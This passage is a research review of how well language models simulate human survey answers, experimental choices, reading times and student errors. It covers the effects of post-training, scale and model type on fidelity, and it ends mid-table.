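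A model can respond to evidence about a person and still portray that person badly. In one example, Ye and colleagues wrote a personal record with three habits, concerning scheduling, money and work, and replaced them one at a time with more organised versions. They then asked how much this person would enjoy maintaining employee records, on a scale from 1 to 5. Chiron's expected rating rose gradually, from 2.26 to 2.87, 3.57 and 4.35. Qwen's stayed near the bottom (1.12, 1.11 and 1.25) until the third habit changed, and then jumped to 4.96. Qwen correctly linked being organised with enjoying clerical work, but its simulated person either hated the work or loved it. Ye and colleagues didn't run this example on the frontier models, so it doesn't show whether a stronger model's ratings would rise more gradually.

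The models were also weak at inferring traits from people's writing. Across five collections of text, the four general-purpose models' estimates had an average correlation of 0.320 to 0.353 with people's own questionnaire scores, which corresponds to roughly 10% to 12% of the variation between people. Chiron's correlation was 0.390, which corresponds to about 15%.

Ye and colleagues also measured how much the models' estimates of the "Big Five" personality traits, inferred from Reddit posts, varied from person to person. The standard deviation of the frontier models' estimates was 38% to 41% of that of the human scores, compared with 52% for Qwen and 57% for Chiron. Ye and colleagues treat this narrower spread as a bias, which it would be in a simulated population, but it may be close to ideal for a forecast about an individual.

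When a predictor has a correlation of r with people's scores, the predictions with the smallest average squared error have a standard deviation of only r times the human one. The rest of the variation is unpredictable from the available information, so the best guess stays near the average. With r at about 0.34, good forecasts should vary only about a third as much as people do. The frontier models were not far from that. (The match is approximate, because the correlations come from five collections of text and the spreads from one.)

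To turn those forecasts into realistic participants, a researcher would have to restore the unpredictable variation by adding random differences with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²), or 94% of the human one. The simulated population would then have the right spread, but the correlation between each person and their simulated counterpart would fall from r to r², here from 0.34 to about 0.12. A stronger model can reduce this trade-off only by finding more information about the person in the record. The frontier models lead Qwen by at most four percentage points, which suggests that such gains have so far been small.

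## Does post-training undo the gains from scale?

Post-training undoes some of the gains from scale, but how much depends on how researchers get answers from a model. A post-trained assistant often matches human behaviour less well than its base model when researchers read off its probability for each answer or have it answer as one participant at a time. But large assistants do better than their base models when asked what percentage of people would give each answer.

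Comparing an assistant with its own base model is the best way to isolate the effect of post-training, because the two have the same size, architecture and pre-training text.

### Base models and assistants on Psych-201

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, by Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), is the largest comparison of this kind. They built Psych-201, a set of transcripts that each cover one person's whole session, with about 26 million responses from hundreds of experiments. For example, participants in one experiment saw strings of letters such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and pressed one key for English words and another for everything else. The loss is again the negative log-likelihood (NLL).

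Binz and colleagues tested models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. For each experiment, they expressed the difference in loss between a post-trained model and its base model as a Cohen's d, then averaged over experiments. Models trained to follow instructions did worse than their base models by 0.11 on average, those trained to reason step by step by 0.14, and those trained to process images by 0.07. The base model did better in almost every direct comparison.

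These effects are small, since by convention even a d of 0.2 is small. If the losses were normally distributed, a randomly chosen loss from a reasoning model would be higher than one from its base model about 54% of the time. But d divides the difference by the whole spread of losses, including the spread that exists because some behaviour is much harder to predict. So even with a small d, the base model could have the lower loss nearly every time the two are compared on the same behaviour.

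The average gap between base and instruction-tuned models has also grown, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Newer Qwen base models predict people better than older ones, but the study measures that improvement in NLL and the gap in d, so the two can't be combined to show whether newer instruction-tuned models are better or worse than older ones. The generations also differ in the sizes available. The best model overall was the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, and the latest generations have no base model that large.

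Post-training reduced fidelity in every type of experiment, with the largest drops in language and reasoning. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior*, a news report on the study, reports average gaps of 0.18 for language, 0.12 for reasoning and 0.06 for economic games. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models do well on language tasks because they are models of human language. In their view, base models also pick up people's reasoning errors, which later training for correct answers overwrites.

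Overconfidence may explain part of the higher loss, but not all of it, because the post-trained models were also less accurate. Post-training must therefore have changed which answer they assigned the highest probability.

The prompt format doesn't explain the gap either. Assistants normally receive text with special markers that separate the user's words from the model's. The prompts used for the main results didn't include these markers, but adding them made the assistants worse.

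Binz and colleagues also tested whether personas help. They began each transcript with a short interview giving the participant's real age, gender, nationality and education, along with any recorded diagnoses and questionnaire answers. This barely changed the loss for either base models or assistants (d between −0.02 and 0.02). It made no real difference even in developmental experiments, where people's behaviour is known to vary with age.

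This is good evidence against adding demographics to a record of someone's behaviour. It is weaker evidence against personas in general, because the transcript already shows how the person has behaved, and details such as age may add little to that. Simulated participants usually start without such a history. In HumanStudy-Bench, where they did, demographic details raised the average score slightly.

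All of these results come from open-weight models. Developers of proprietary flagship models generally don't offer the base versions, so outside researchers can't measure how post-training changed these models.

### How training narrows the answers

Entropy measures how evenly a set of probabilities is spread over the possible answers. Divided by its maximum, it runs from 0 to 1:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln k

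Here pᵢ is the probability of answer i and k is the number of answers. With two answers, an even split has an entropy of 1, a 70–30 split 0.88 and a 90–10 split 0.47. If everyone gives the same answer, the entropy is 0.

Pre-training preserves this spread. Suppose that 60% of the writers in the training text answer a question with A and 40% with B. A base model minimises its average loss by giving A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4, because any other split would give the text a lower probability. Pre-training therefore pushes the model to learn every answer that people give, including those that few people approve of.

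Reward-based training has a different goal. The model gets a reward for each answer, often from a second model that has learned which answers people prefer, and a penalty for moving away from its base model. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the probabilities that result if this training fully succeeds:

p(y) = p_base(y) e^(βr(y)) / Σ p_base(y′) e^(βr(y′))

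The reward for answer y is r(y), and β sets the weight of the reward relative to the penalty. The sum in the denominator runs over all possible answers and makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the reward for A is only 0.1 higher than the reward for B. With β = 10, the 60–40 split becomes 80–20. With β = 30, it becomes 97–3, and the entropy falls from 0.97 to about 0.2. So a slight preference among raters can lead the model to give the same answer almost every time.

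If the raters slightly prefer B instead, β = 30 gives B a probability of 93%, even though most writers chose A. This could explain why accuracy fell on Psych-201. Raising the temperature wouldn't make A more probable than B.

Dierking and colleagues trained models towards one side of a cultural value, such as individualism over collectivism. The models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions when the prompt didn't specify a view. With more training, they also got worse at taking the opposite side when told to. In most of these failures, the models also couldn't recognise which answer matched the requested view, and few of the failures were outright refusals. The training was deliberately one-sided, unlike the mixture that commercial assistants receive, but the results suggest that a role-play instruction can't be relied on to bring back views that post-training has suppressed.

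### Rewards are not the only cause

Many developers start post-training with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked examples. This uses the same kind of loss as pre-training, but if each prompt has only one approved answer, the model minimises its loss by giving that answer a probability of 1.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model through post-training. They generated 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, stories and mathematics problems, and measured how much the outputs differed in meaning. The reasoning version retained 38% of the base model's diversity after supervised fine-tuning, which used examples written by only two other models, and still retained 38% at the end of post-training. The ordinary assistant ended with 34%. Versions that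 went straight from the base model to reward-based training retained 93%.

The rewards in those last versions came largely from checkable tasks such as mathematics and programming, so they did little to push the models toward one style of story or one opinion. The result therefore fits the formula above, but it rules out the idea that every use of rewards destroys diversity. Turning off written reasoning in the reasoning version didn't restore the lost variety, so the narrowing was in the model's parameters.

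More varied text isn't necessarily closer to human behaviour. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, ran a more direct test by telling models to choose among options with given probabilities. They measured the total variation distance between the target probabilities and the models' choices over 200 runs. For the OLMo 2 base model, the distance was 0.236. It rose to 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

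The assistant versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen also did worse than their base models, although Mistral's developer describes only supervised fine-tuning for its assistant. A version of Qwen trained on trillions of extra tokens, mostly code, but without instruction training did as well as its base model (0.168 against 0.203), while the Qwen assistant scored 0.540. More training is therefore not harmful in itself. Post-training on human behaviour can raise fidelity, as it did for Centaur, a Llama model trained on Psych-101, and for Ye and colleagues' Chiron.

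### Questions on which people agree

The best models on SimBench are all assistants, which seems to contradict the Psych-201 result. Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that the effect of post-training depended on how much people disagreed. On questions where nearly everyone gave the same answer, post-training raised the score by up to 40 points. The gain shrank as the entropy of people's answers rose and reached zero at about 0.8, which is a split of about 76–24 on a question with two options. Above that, post-training lowered the score.

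The correlation between human entropy and the gain from post-training was −0.942. It describes averages over groups of questions with similar entropy, so it overstates how well entropy predicts the gain on any single question.

The mechanism above would produce this pattern, because concentrating predictions on one answer helps when most people choose that answer and hurts when they are divided. But part of the base models' advantage on divisive questions may come from spreading their predictions across the answers whatever the question. Always predicting an even split would be nearly perfect on the most divisive questions and very poor on the others. Most base models in SimBench scored only slightly better than an even split overall, so their success on divisive questions doesn't prove that they can predict how opinion divides.

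Hu and colleagues also estimated that post-training reduced the score by 1.74 points by lowering the entropy of the models' predictions. The remaining direct effect, which they attribute to better instruction-following, increased it by 6.46 points, for a total gain of 4.72.

### Stating a percentage and acting on it

Binz and colleagues score every model on its token probabilities, while SimBench scores assistants on the percentages in their written answers, a method that suits assistants much better.

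The direct effect of +6.46 combines the benefit of post-training with the benefit of stating percentages, because all the assistants answered that way and none of the base models did. The −1.74 probably understates how much post-training narrows a role-played participant's choices, because it comes from stated percentages, which show less narrowing.

Jang and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4o described a distribution of answers more accurately than it reproduced one. When told to choose A with a probability of 70% and B with 30%, it chose A in all 200 runs, but when asked to describe the distribution, it gave 70 and 30. The prompt contained those numbers, but the same gap appeared on 100 American survey questions where the prompt did not. When GPT-4o answered as 100 different people, the average total variation distance (TVD) from the real answers was 0.46, compared with 0.22 when it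 stated the percentages in a single reply.

Better-chosen personas, modelled on real respondents to each question, didn't help (the distance was 0.48), because each simulated person was too consistent. In a smaller test with 50 repeats, 57% of person-question pairs produced the same answer every time.

Raising the temperature can't fix the worst cases. On some of the artificial tasks, GPT-4o's top answer was more than a million times as probable as the next one. A 70–30 split would require a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's service allows at most 2. *Speak vs. Know* (2026), which tests a way of balancing a model's behaviour against its knowledge, found that raising the temperature sometimes matched the balanced distribution but never clearly beat it. Changing the wording and the order of the options from one simulated person to the next worked better, reducing GPT-4o's distance from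 0.46 to 0.36.

Stated percentages have an advantage on more than one benchmark. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) used them because Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto had found them better than both token probabilities and lists of sampled answers. Huang and colleagues found the same tendency on nine tasks, except in models trained on behavioural data, which did better when simulating individuals.

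So both findings can be true of the same assistant. Post-training can leave a model's knowledge of how people answer largely intact and improve its forecasts of outcomes, while making it worse at role-playing individual participants.

### Single choices and repeated games

The scoring method doesn't explain everything, because assistants can beat their base models on token probabilities too. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of base models and assistants on 10,050 human decisions in games with several rounds, such as bargaining over a sum of money. The study measured how strongly each model's token probabilities correlated with people's choices. Excluding pairs in which a model rarely gave a valid answer or neither model predicted people well, the base model won 213 comparisons and the assistant won 22.

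The result reversed for choices without a history. Assistants reproduced human choices better than base models in games played only once, by 57 wins to 14, and in choices between lotteries, by 62 to 28. They also did better in the first round of the bargaining games, by 61 to 32, but the base models did better from the second round onwards, by 82 to 4.

Shapira and colleagues argue that post-training shifts predictions towards how people ought to behave. In the single-round games, the assistants' predictions were closer to game theory's standard solution, and people's choices were also fairly close to it. Over several rounds, people retaliate, return favours and respond to bluffs, and the base models captured this better. Base models still did better in 105 of 108 comparisons when the models were asked to predict what a human would do. Presenting the task as a prediction was therefore not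 enough, which suggests that the stated percentages are what help assistants.

The role of history may also help explain why Psych-201 and SimBench disagree. Almost every response in a Psych-201 transcript follows earlier responses by the same person, whereas every SimBench question stands alone. Psych-201 also mixes repeated games with single-round ones, which could be why its gap was smallest for economic games.

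### What happens as models grow

In Shapira and colleagues' repeated games, the base models' advantage over assistants increased with size. In bargaining, the base models' correlation with human choices was typically 0.22 higher than the assistants' for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, and 0.36 higher for those with at least 14 billion. Larger assistants may still have done better than smaller ones, but they gained less from their size than the base models did.

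With stated percentages, size had the opposite effect. Hu and colleagues scored OLMo 2 after each stage of post-training:

| Stage | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.6 | 13.8 | 15.9 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | −11.4 | −20.5 | 11.3 |
| After training on preferred answers | −19.6 | 9.4 | 19.8 |
| Final assistant | −21.4 | 9.6 | 18.3 |

The smallest model got worse at every stage and ended 24 points below its base. The largest got worse in supervised fine-tuning but recovered in the next stage and finished 2.4 points above its base. The difference between sizes is larger in Qwen2.5, where the 3-billion-parameter model lost 21 points and the 72-billion-parameter model gained 14. Small assistants seem to lack the skill to state a realistic distribution.

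A researcher who needs only the percentages for a population can therefore expect a larger assistant to be better, at least up to the sizes tested. A base model may be better for simulating a person who makes a series of choices, but most proprietary flagships aren't available as base models.

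## Can a model be too accurate to imitate people?

Besides post-training, greater ability might make models less like people. People forget facts, miscalculate and take mental shortcuts, so a model that makes fewer mistakes can't match them unless it can reproduce their mistakes.

This argument assumes that people often get certain tasks wrong, that more capable models get those tasks right, and that a model can't suppress that ability when it simulates a person. If a share h of people and a share m of simulated participants answer a question correctly, the total variation distance between the two groups' answer distributions is at least |m − h|. With 40% of people and 95% of simulated participants correct, the distance is at least 0.55.

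By the same arithmetic, a model that is less accurate than people imitates them better as it improves, because m moves closer to h. Fidelity should therefore rise with the model's ability until it matches human accuracy, and then fall. This argument doesn't apply to matters of opinion, which have no correct answer.

### Errors that came and went

The cognitive reflection test consists of questions with a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a colony of bats doubles in size every day and fills a cave in 60 days, how many days did it take to fill half the cave? Many people say 30, but the answer is 59.

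*Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2023) compared people with ten OpenAI models on 150 newly written questions of this kind.

| | Correct | Tempting wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% |
| People | 38% | 55% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% |

The smallest models rarely gave the tempting answer, because most of their replies made no sense. As models grew, they began to make this human error, then made it more often than people, and then stopped making it. The total variation distance between ChatGPT-4's answers and people's was at least 0.58, but GPT-3's answers were also far from people's, in the opposite direction.

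GPT-3 made errors even when it had the relevant facts. Hagendorff and Fabi (2023) also asked it trick questions, such as where whales have their gills, in an earlier version of the study, *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*. GPT-3 fell for 72% of these, although it gave the facts needed to spot every trick when asked about them directly.

The later models' accuracy didn't depend on writing out their reasoning, since ChatGPT-4 still got 88% of the reflection questions right when told to give only a short answer. OpenAI hasn't published enough about these models to show whether size, training data or post-training made the later ones more accurate.

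In more recent studies, models avoid some classic errors but still make others. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that the latest commercial models no longer make the errors that earlier studies found on classic tests. In *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models*, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini beat people on a logic task in nearly every condition, but still showed the availability heuristic, which means judging something common because examples come easily to mind.

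### Guesses that are too good

Aher and colleagues asked simulated people to estimate quantities such as the melting point of aluminium, which is 660 °C. The median human guess was 240 °C, and the middle half of the guesses spanned 532 degrees. With GPT-4, the median was exactly 660 °C and at least half of the answers were identical. Aher and colleagues call this the hyper-accuracy distortion.

They suspected that post-training was responsible, and their tables support this. The original GPT-3 model, davinci, was a base model, and its median guess for aluminium was 435, with a spread of 887 degrees. The middle half of its guesses were not all identical on any of the ten questions. In three successive post-trained versions, they were identical on four, seven and all ten questions. The versions may have differed in other ways too, but the pattern fits the Psych-201 result that post-training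 did the most harm in language and reasoning tasks. Davinci's varied guesses weren't always humanlike, though. Its median for the boiling point of water in degrees Fahrenheit was 100, while people's was 200 and the correct answer is 212.

The last of the three post-trained versions is the GPT-3 model that gave the trap answer to 80% of the reflection questions. So it recalled facts much more accurately than people but was much worse at avoiding traps. Whether a model is too accurate to imitate people therefore depends on the task.

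### Unlike people, but not more rational

A model can also behave differently from people without being more accurate. Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) used the 11–20 money request game in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets 20 extra shekels.

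Asking for 20 is safe. A player who expects the other to do that should ask for 19, a player who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on, so lower requests suggest more steps of reasoning about the opponent. In equilibrium, every request that players use must earn the same amount, 20 shekels. If p(k+1) is the probability that the opponent asks for k+1, then

k + 20 × p(k+1) = 20

This gives probabilities of 5% for 20, 10% for 19, 15% for 18, 20% for 17, 25% for 16 and 25% for 15.

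People don't reason quite that far. In Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein's original experiment, 32% of the 108 participants asked for 17 and 30% for 18. Gao and colleagues ran eight models 1,000 times each in early 2024. The advanced models mostly asked for 19 or 20, except GPT-3.5, whose requests covered the whole range and varied more than people's. When a change in the rules led people to ask for 19 more often, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus gave the same answers as before.

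Greater skill doesn't explain why these models behaved differently from people. Against the original participants, asking for 17 would have earned 23 shekels on average, because 30% of them asked for 18, while asking for 19 would have earned about 20.2. The game is good evidence that larger models of that generation weren't reliably more humanlike, but it doesn't support the argument that a model can be too accurate to imitate people.

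Some newer models show a similar pattern. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested seven models for six biases in business decisions. Only anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number, moved their answers in the human direction. For four of the other five biases, all seven models leaned the opposite way, whereas an unbiased model would not lean either way. With five scenarios per bias, though, this reversal was statistically reliable only for framing, the effect of describing the same options as gains or losses.

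### Reading times and rare words

The best evidence that ability alone can reduce fidelity comes from reading, because the models in these studies had no post-training. People take longer to read a word that they don't expect. Researchers measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal:

surprisal = −log₂ p(word | preceding words)

A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has 10 bits. To test a model, researchers calculate the surprisal of each word in a text and check how well it predicts the time people spent reading that word.

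Suppose a text says that the capital of Burkina Faso is Ouagadougou. A large model might give the name a probability of 0.9, which is a surprisal of 0.15 bits. For a reader who has barely heard of the city, the surprisal might be 10 bits. If each bit adds 4 milliseconds to the reading time, the model underestimates the delay by about 39 milliseconds.

Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler (2023), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit...*, report this kind of error in two families of open-weight base models. The models that were better at predicting text were worse at predicting reading times, and the larger ones underestimated the time people spent on names. In a 2024 follow-up with Shisen Yue, Oh and Schuler found that the problem was worst for the rarest words, which larger models predicted too accurately.

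Very weak models also do badly. In another 2023 paper, Oh and Schuler found that the fit to reading times was best after about two billion tokens of training, less than 1% of the text used to train GPT-3, and then got worse.

This seems to conflict with the finding by Ziems and colleagues that base models predict survey answers and experimental choices better as training compute grows. But a base model learns to predict what people write, and the writer of that sentence already knew the name of the capital. A model that predicts the writer well can therefore predict readers badly, since they may not know the name. A large model might still forecast reading times well if a researcher asked for them directly, because surprisal reflects only the model's own word predictions.

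### Playing someone who knows less

People can imitate someone who knows less than they do, at least roughly. The argument depends mainly on whether models can do the same, and most of the recent evidence comes from simulated pupils and test-takers.

Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfectly Imperfect*, gave 473 adults two four-question reflection tests, one established and one new. They then ran the tests on simulated participants with assigned personality traits and levels of reflection. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered every question correctly for every participant, including those whose descriptions specified the lowest level of reflection. The share of tempting wrong answers, calculated from the published gaps, was:

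| | Established test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| People | 33% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 33% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 18% | 16% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 10% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% |

The newer Claude matched people's error rate on the established test, so a newer model isn't always less like people. However, Weatherhead and colleagues picked Sonnet 5, Gemini and DeepSeek for the full study because these models had made such errors in a trial run. The errors were also spread across simulated participants differently than across people. On the new test, 49% to 82% of the three models' simulated participants got full marks, compared with 8% of people. Most of the other simulated participants scored zero or one, while 69% of people scored between one and three.

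Simulated children were even less realistic. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) compared six models with 2,359 Norwegian pupils on reading tests. The pupils got about 69% of the questions right, while the models, instructed to answer as a typical fifth-grader, got between 96% and 99% right. The stronger Gemini and GPT models scored slightly higher than the weaker ones. Random guessing matched the spread of the pupils' scores more closely than any model did. This is partly because the instructions described the same typical pupil every time.

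Balog and Bakken then limited what the models could remember. A model read the text, wrote down at most four facts and answered from those facts alone. This cut the gap between the models' and pupils' average scores from 28.5 to 3.1 percentage points for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and from 28.7 to 12.9 for GPT-5.4. But the limited models still often made mistakes on different questions from the pupils. Across questions, their success rates correlated with the pupils' at only 0.30 (Flash-Lite) and 0.22 (GPT-5.4), compared with 0.90 between two separate groups of pupils.

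Other studies suggest that the strongest models are better at holding knowledge back. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026), models played characters who couldn't hear or understand a conversation included in the prompt. Zhang measured how often the characters used its contents, after subtracting lucky guesses. When the conversation was in a language the character didn't know, the rate rose from 14 percentage points for a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters to 83 points for one with 9 billion. Yet five of six proprietary models stayed at or below 9 points in the main tests, and GPT-6 Sol stayed at or below 1. This ability can depend on the prompt's format, since changing the format raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate from 0 to 21 points.

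Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, also found that more capable models generally strayed less from the knowledge and misconceptions assigned to a simulated pupil. The comparison was unusually hard on GPT-5.3-chat because it used moments at which that model had already shown too much knowledge. Earlier dialogue generally made the problem worse. On subtraction problems, GPT-5.3-chat departed from the assigned profile in 62% of runs when given only a teacher's question, and in 70% to 90% when the question followed earlier dialogue. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) suggests a likely reason, which is that simulated students treat any sign of correction as a cue to abandon their misconception and work out the right answer.

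Zhang and Xu's team measured whether models followed a description, not whether they behaved like real people. Their results still show that greater ability can help a model stay within someone else's limits. So the third premise is too strong as a general rule, though it describes Sonnet 4.6 and the simulated fifth-graders well.

### Knowing the answer and predicting the mistake

Getting a broadly capable model to act like a learner is difficult, a problem that *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) calls the competence paradox. But knowing the right answer may help a model predict a wrong one, just as an experienced teacher can often tell where a pupil will go wrong.

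*HACHIMI-II* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator built on this idea. It asks the model to predict what a particular pupil will do next, rather than to play the pupil. The model summarises the pupil's earlier answers, infers what the pupil can do and where an error is likely, and then writes an answer within those limits. In one example problem, someone walks to a town at 10 metres a minute and returns at 15. The correct average speed is 12, but the system predicted that the pupil would average the two speeds and answer 12.5. The real pupil did get the problem wrong, while three role-play methods using the same model all answered 12.

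On a Brazilian school exam, real students got 39% of the questions right, HACHIMI-II's simulated students 38%, and the role-play versions about 82%. HACHIMI-II also ranked students fairly well, with a correlation of 0.67 between real and simulated scores.

It was much worse at predicting individual answers. It predicted whether a student would get an exam question right with 63% accuracy, compared with 61% for always predicting that the student would get it wrong. On a Chinese mathematics dataset, its accuracy was 75%, compared with 83% for always predicting that the student would get it right.

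Asking a model to predict what a person would do, instead of playing that person, probably isn't enough by itself. Zhang found that models leaked almost as much hidden information when they wrote a character's line from the position of the scene's author as when they played the character. Jiang and colleagues also added an explicit estimate of what the student knew, and they attribute most of the improvement in their tests to that estimate.

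Training can also teach a model to make particular mistakes. Ross and Andreas (2025), in *Learning to Make MISTAKEs*, trained models on artificial examples of faulty reasoning, which made them better at simulating students' wrong answers. In *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026), models trained on ten misconceptions at once learned to reproduce each one and could still solve problems correctly. A highly capable model can therefore imitate human errors, although an ordinary role-play prompt may not bring them out.

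### Closer to the brain

Larger models also contain more of the information needed to predict human brain activity. *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI*, by Antonello, Vaidya and Huth, used brain scans of three people listening to language. In this kind of study, researchers run the same words through a model, fit a formula that predicts brain activity from the model's internal numbers, and test the formula on new recordings. The correlation between predicted and real brain activity rose by about 15% between 125 million and 30 billion parameters, with roughly equal gains from each doubling in model size.

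Later work suggests this trend has limits. Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues compared eight model sizes at 34 points in training in *From Language to Cognition* (2025). Once they controlled for how many of a model's internal numbers the formula could use, size didn't reliably predict how well the model matched the brain. The link between predicting the next word and matching the brain also faded once models surpassed human language proficiency.

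Tests based on brain activity and reading times can give opposite results because they use the model differently. The formula for predicting brain activity uses whatever is useful inside the model and ignores the rest, whereas surprisal is calculated directly from the model's predictions. A large model may therefore contain more information about human language processing even as its predictions become less like people's.

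### Does the process have to be human?

Roundtable's *AI Capability isn't Humanness* argues more broadly that models will become less humanlike as they scale. People think with little working memory, limited experience and often little time. A language model learns from far more text than anyone could read, and developers can keep adding parameters and computation. According to the essay, people and models may give the same answer by different processes, and scaling does not make those processes more alike.

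Roundtable sells a service that verifies whether an internet user is human, so it has a commercial interest in the claim that people and AI will remain distinguishable, though that doesn't make the argument wrong. The essay's main claim is about processes, and it allows that outputs might become more similar with scale. For many uses, such as estimating what share of people support a policy, similar outputs are enough, even if the model's memory doesn't work like a person's.

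The process matters more when a researcher has no human data to check the output against. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, argue that models generalise to text with similar wording, even when its meaning differs. They made small changes to moral scenarios on which GPT models had closely matched people. In one, a person cuts off a local elder's beard "to shame him", which they changed to "to shave him". On a scale from −4 to 4, people's average moral rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4's rose only from −3.90 to −3.82. Here GPT-4 responded too little to the change in meaning, and a more capable model might well come closer to people.

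## Do proprietary, dearer or longer-reasoning models beat open-weight ones?

Proprietary models have reproduced human behaviour slightly better than open-weight ones on average, but scores differ more within each group than between the two. Longer reasoning has usually made little difference, and a model's price poorly predicts its score.

### Proprietary against open-weight

| Benchmark | Proprietary | Open-weight | What the figures are |
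|---|---|---|---|
| SimBench | 40.80 | 34.52 | Best model of each kind |
| SP-ABCBench | 59.33 | 56.90 | Averages of ten proprietary entries and two open-weight ones |
| HumanStudy-Bench | 0.450 | 0.428 | Averages of four proprietary and six open-weight models, each with its best specification |

Proprietary models lead in every row, but not by much. On SimBench, the whole lead comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-4.1 scored 34.55, practically the same as the best open-weight model, DeepSeek-R1. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 28.99 at its higher reasoning setting, about the same as the largest Llama 3.1 (28.40).

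On SP-ABCBench, Li and colleagues tested only two open-weight models. Llama 4 Maverick scored 58.68, which implies a score of about 55.1 for Qwen3 Next 80B. The proprietary models' scores differed by up to 13 points, more than five times the gap between the proprietary and open-weight averages. GPT-4.1 scored lowest among the proprietary models, although it had been among the best at SimBench's forecasts, so a model worth paying for as a forecaster may be a bad choice for role-play.

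The average scores of proprietary and open-weight models also depend on which models the researchers included. For example, the average for all of SimBench's open-weight models would be low mainly because many of them are small.

A model's age also affects the comparison. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less on general benchmarks. A proprietary model's lead may therefore amount to only a few months and disappear when researchers compare it with a slightly later open-weight model. The models also differ in training, which outsiders can't adjust for because developers of proprietary models disclose little about it.

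Whether a model is proprietary or open-weight doesn't explain how much worse it does on particular groups either. When Hu and colleagues asked models about a specific group instead of the general public, scores fell by 1.3 points for the open-weight DeepSeek-V3, 3.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 3.8 for the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 and 3.9 for GPT-4.1.

Most of these models date from 2025. The comparison by Ye and colleagues comes closest to covering the flagships of late 2026. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 predicted individuals slightly better than a 35-billion-parameter open-weight Qwen model, but made much larger errors in effect sizes. *The Silicon Sample Benchmark*, a project cited in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), may test new flagships more directly. Models predict the results of a megastudy before anyone has seen them, so they can't have memorised the answers.

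### What three open-weight families can do

Lee and Wang (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, tested whether open-weight models reproduce the correlations between people's psychological traits. They used a panel of 2,058 people who had filled in 15 psychological questionnaires. For each of 40 panel members, they gave a model the person's exact answers to one questionnaire, such as one on personality, and had it fill in another, such as one on empathy. They calculated the correlation between the two scores across the 40 simulated people and compared it with the correlation in the whole panel.

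They did this for 139 combinations of questionnaires:

| Model | Agreement with the human correlations (r) | Correct direction | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 0.70 | 87% | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 0.73 | 86% | 0.32 |
| Qwen3.8, 27 billion | 0.70 | 83% | 0.19 |

Correlations calculated from 40 real people agreed with those from the full panel at only 0.81. Even a perfect simulation of 40 people could hardly do better, so an agreement of 0.7 is better than it looks. The three families did about equally well, although Llama has more than twice as many parameters as the others.

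The models were better at ranking the relationships than at measuring their strength. By chance alone, correlations from 40 real people would be off by about 0.13 on average, while the models were off by 0.19 to 0.32. Lee and Wang didn't compare the models with a simpler method, but their figures allow a rough check. For 75 of the 139 combinations, which pair only distantly related questionnaires, the human correlations have a standard deviation of 0.146. Guessing the average human correlation every time would therefore give an average error of at most 0.146, compared with 0.19 to 0.30 for the models, although that guess requires some human data.

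They also predicted individuals poorly, with correlations between people's real and simulated scores averaging only 0.15 to 0.21. The correlation rose to 0.42 when Llama was given each person's answers to fourteen questionnaires instead of one, so adding information about each person may improve predictions more than changing the model. The study included no proprietary model, so it can't show whether one would have done better.

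### Newer releases can be worse

A researcher who has checked one version of a model may assume that the next version will be at least as good. Lee and Wang tested this with three Llama releases of the same size, 70 billion parameters, on 14 of the combinations:

| Release | Agreement (r) | Correct direction | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
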